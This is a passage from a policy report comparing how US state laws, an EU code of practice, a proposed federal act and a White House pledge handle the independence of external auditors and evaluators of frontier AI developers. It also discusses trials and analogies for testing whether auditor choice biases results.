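| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary code | Yes, in certain circumstances, for developers that sign | Developer |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, introduced in July 2026 | It would be, every six months, for the largest developers | Developer, from licensed verifiers |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge, September 2026 | No | Developer |

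Illinois has the strictest of these laws. A large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", and the auditor must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. This presumably means that the auditor can't own shares in those companies or do other business with them, since a ban on all payments from developers would prevent them from hiring auditors on ordinary terms. A court or regulator may have to decide whether a firm in Accenture's position would qualify. The audit covers compliance with the law, including the requirement to publish a safety framework, so an auditor might find a developer fully compliant without testing how dangerous its models are.

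California's SB 813 regulates the evaluators. An organisation can earn an official designation by showing a state agency its expertise, independence and methods, but developers don't have to hire a designated organisation. AI Frontiers reports that a version of the bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits failed. Kalkar and colleagues, whose paper is probably later, list SB 813 as enacted and name a different agency, so the legislature seems to have passed a revised text. Under Connecticut's law, certification can still help developers in court, which encourages them to get certified but also to look for an easy verifier.

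Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The chapter is part of a voluntary code of practice that leaves much unsettled about what independence means. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still asking experts which independence requirements evaluators should meet, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

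The FRONTIER AI Act, which Congress had not passed as of October 2026, would create a national system of licensed verifiers under the US Commerce Department. An earlier federal draft, from June, would have protected verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This is the reverse of the insurance proposal, because a verifier who carelessly passed a dangerous model would have paid no damages.

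The White House Accord, as quoted by NPR, promises only "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That phrase does not exclude an evaluator whom the developer pays or who has other business with it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that the pledge did not specify who would fund evaluators, what access they would have or whom they would report to.

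Elsewhere, companies mostly assess themselves. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation. Ninety involve self-assessment, only 30 allow for an independent third party, and some offer both. Requirements for independence came mostly from financial regulators and data protection authorities, which had such rules before they addressed AI.

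A law can also favour developers through the evaluation result it requires before the government can act. Anthropic, itself a developer, has circulated a draft bill in Congress under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Even if an entirely independent evaluator found a danger just below that threshold, the government would not act under the bill.

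### Trials and analogies

Embedded assessments, hidden test questions and government testing have each been tried in practice at least once. The trials show that developers can admit outsiders without obvious harm and that outsiders find faults. None of the trials included a similar evaluation without the safeguard for comparison, so they don't show how much any safeguard reduces bias.

The case for pooled funds, licensed verifiers and compulsory insurance rests on comparisons with other industries, some of which fit better than others. Capability tests are even easier to repeat than Gujarat's pollution readings, so a reserve for repeat tests should work at least as well for AI scores. Judging whether a company's safety plans are adequate involves no measurement that could be repeated, so the reserve would help less there.

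The comparison with on-site inspection is weaker. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work inside nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. But in the American examples they cite, inspectors work under statutes and federal regulations and don't depend on an invitation, whereas embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The new laws could supply better evidence if a state randomly assigned auditors to some developers and let the others choose. With six developers audited once a year, the state would need about 44 audits, or more than seven years, to detect an effect of auditor choice as large as the largest effect in Murrie's experiment. With audits every six months, as the FRONTIER AI Act proposes, it would need a little under four years. Researchers could learn faster by randomly assigning evaluators to individual tests instead of whole audits, since several evaluators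 can run the same test on the same model in a week.
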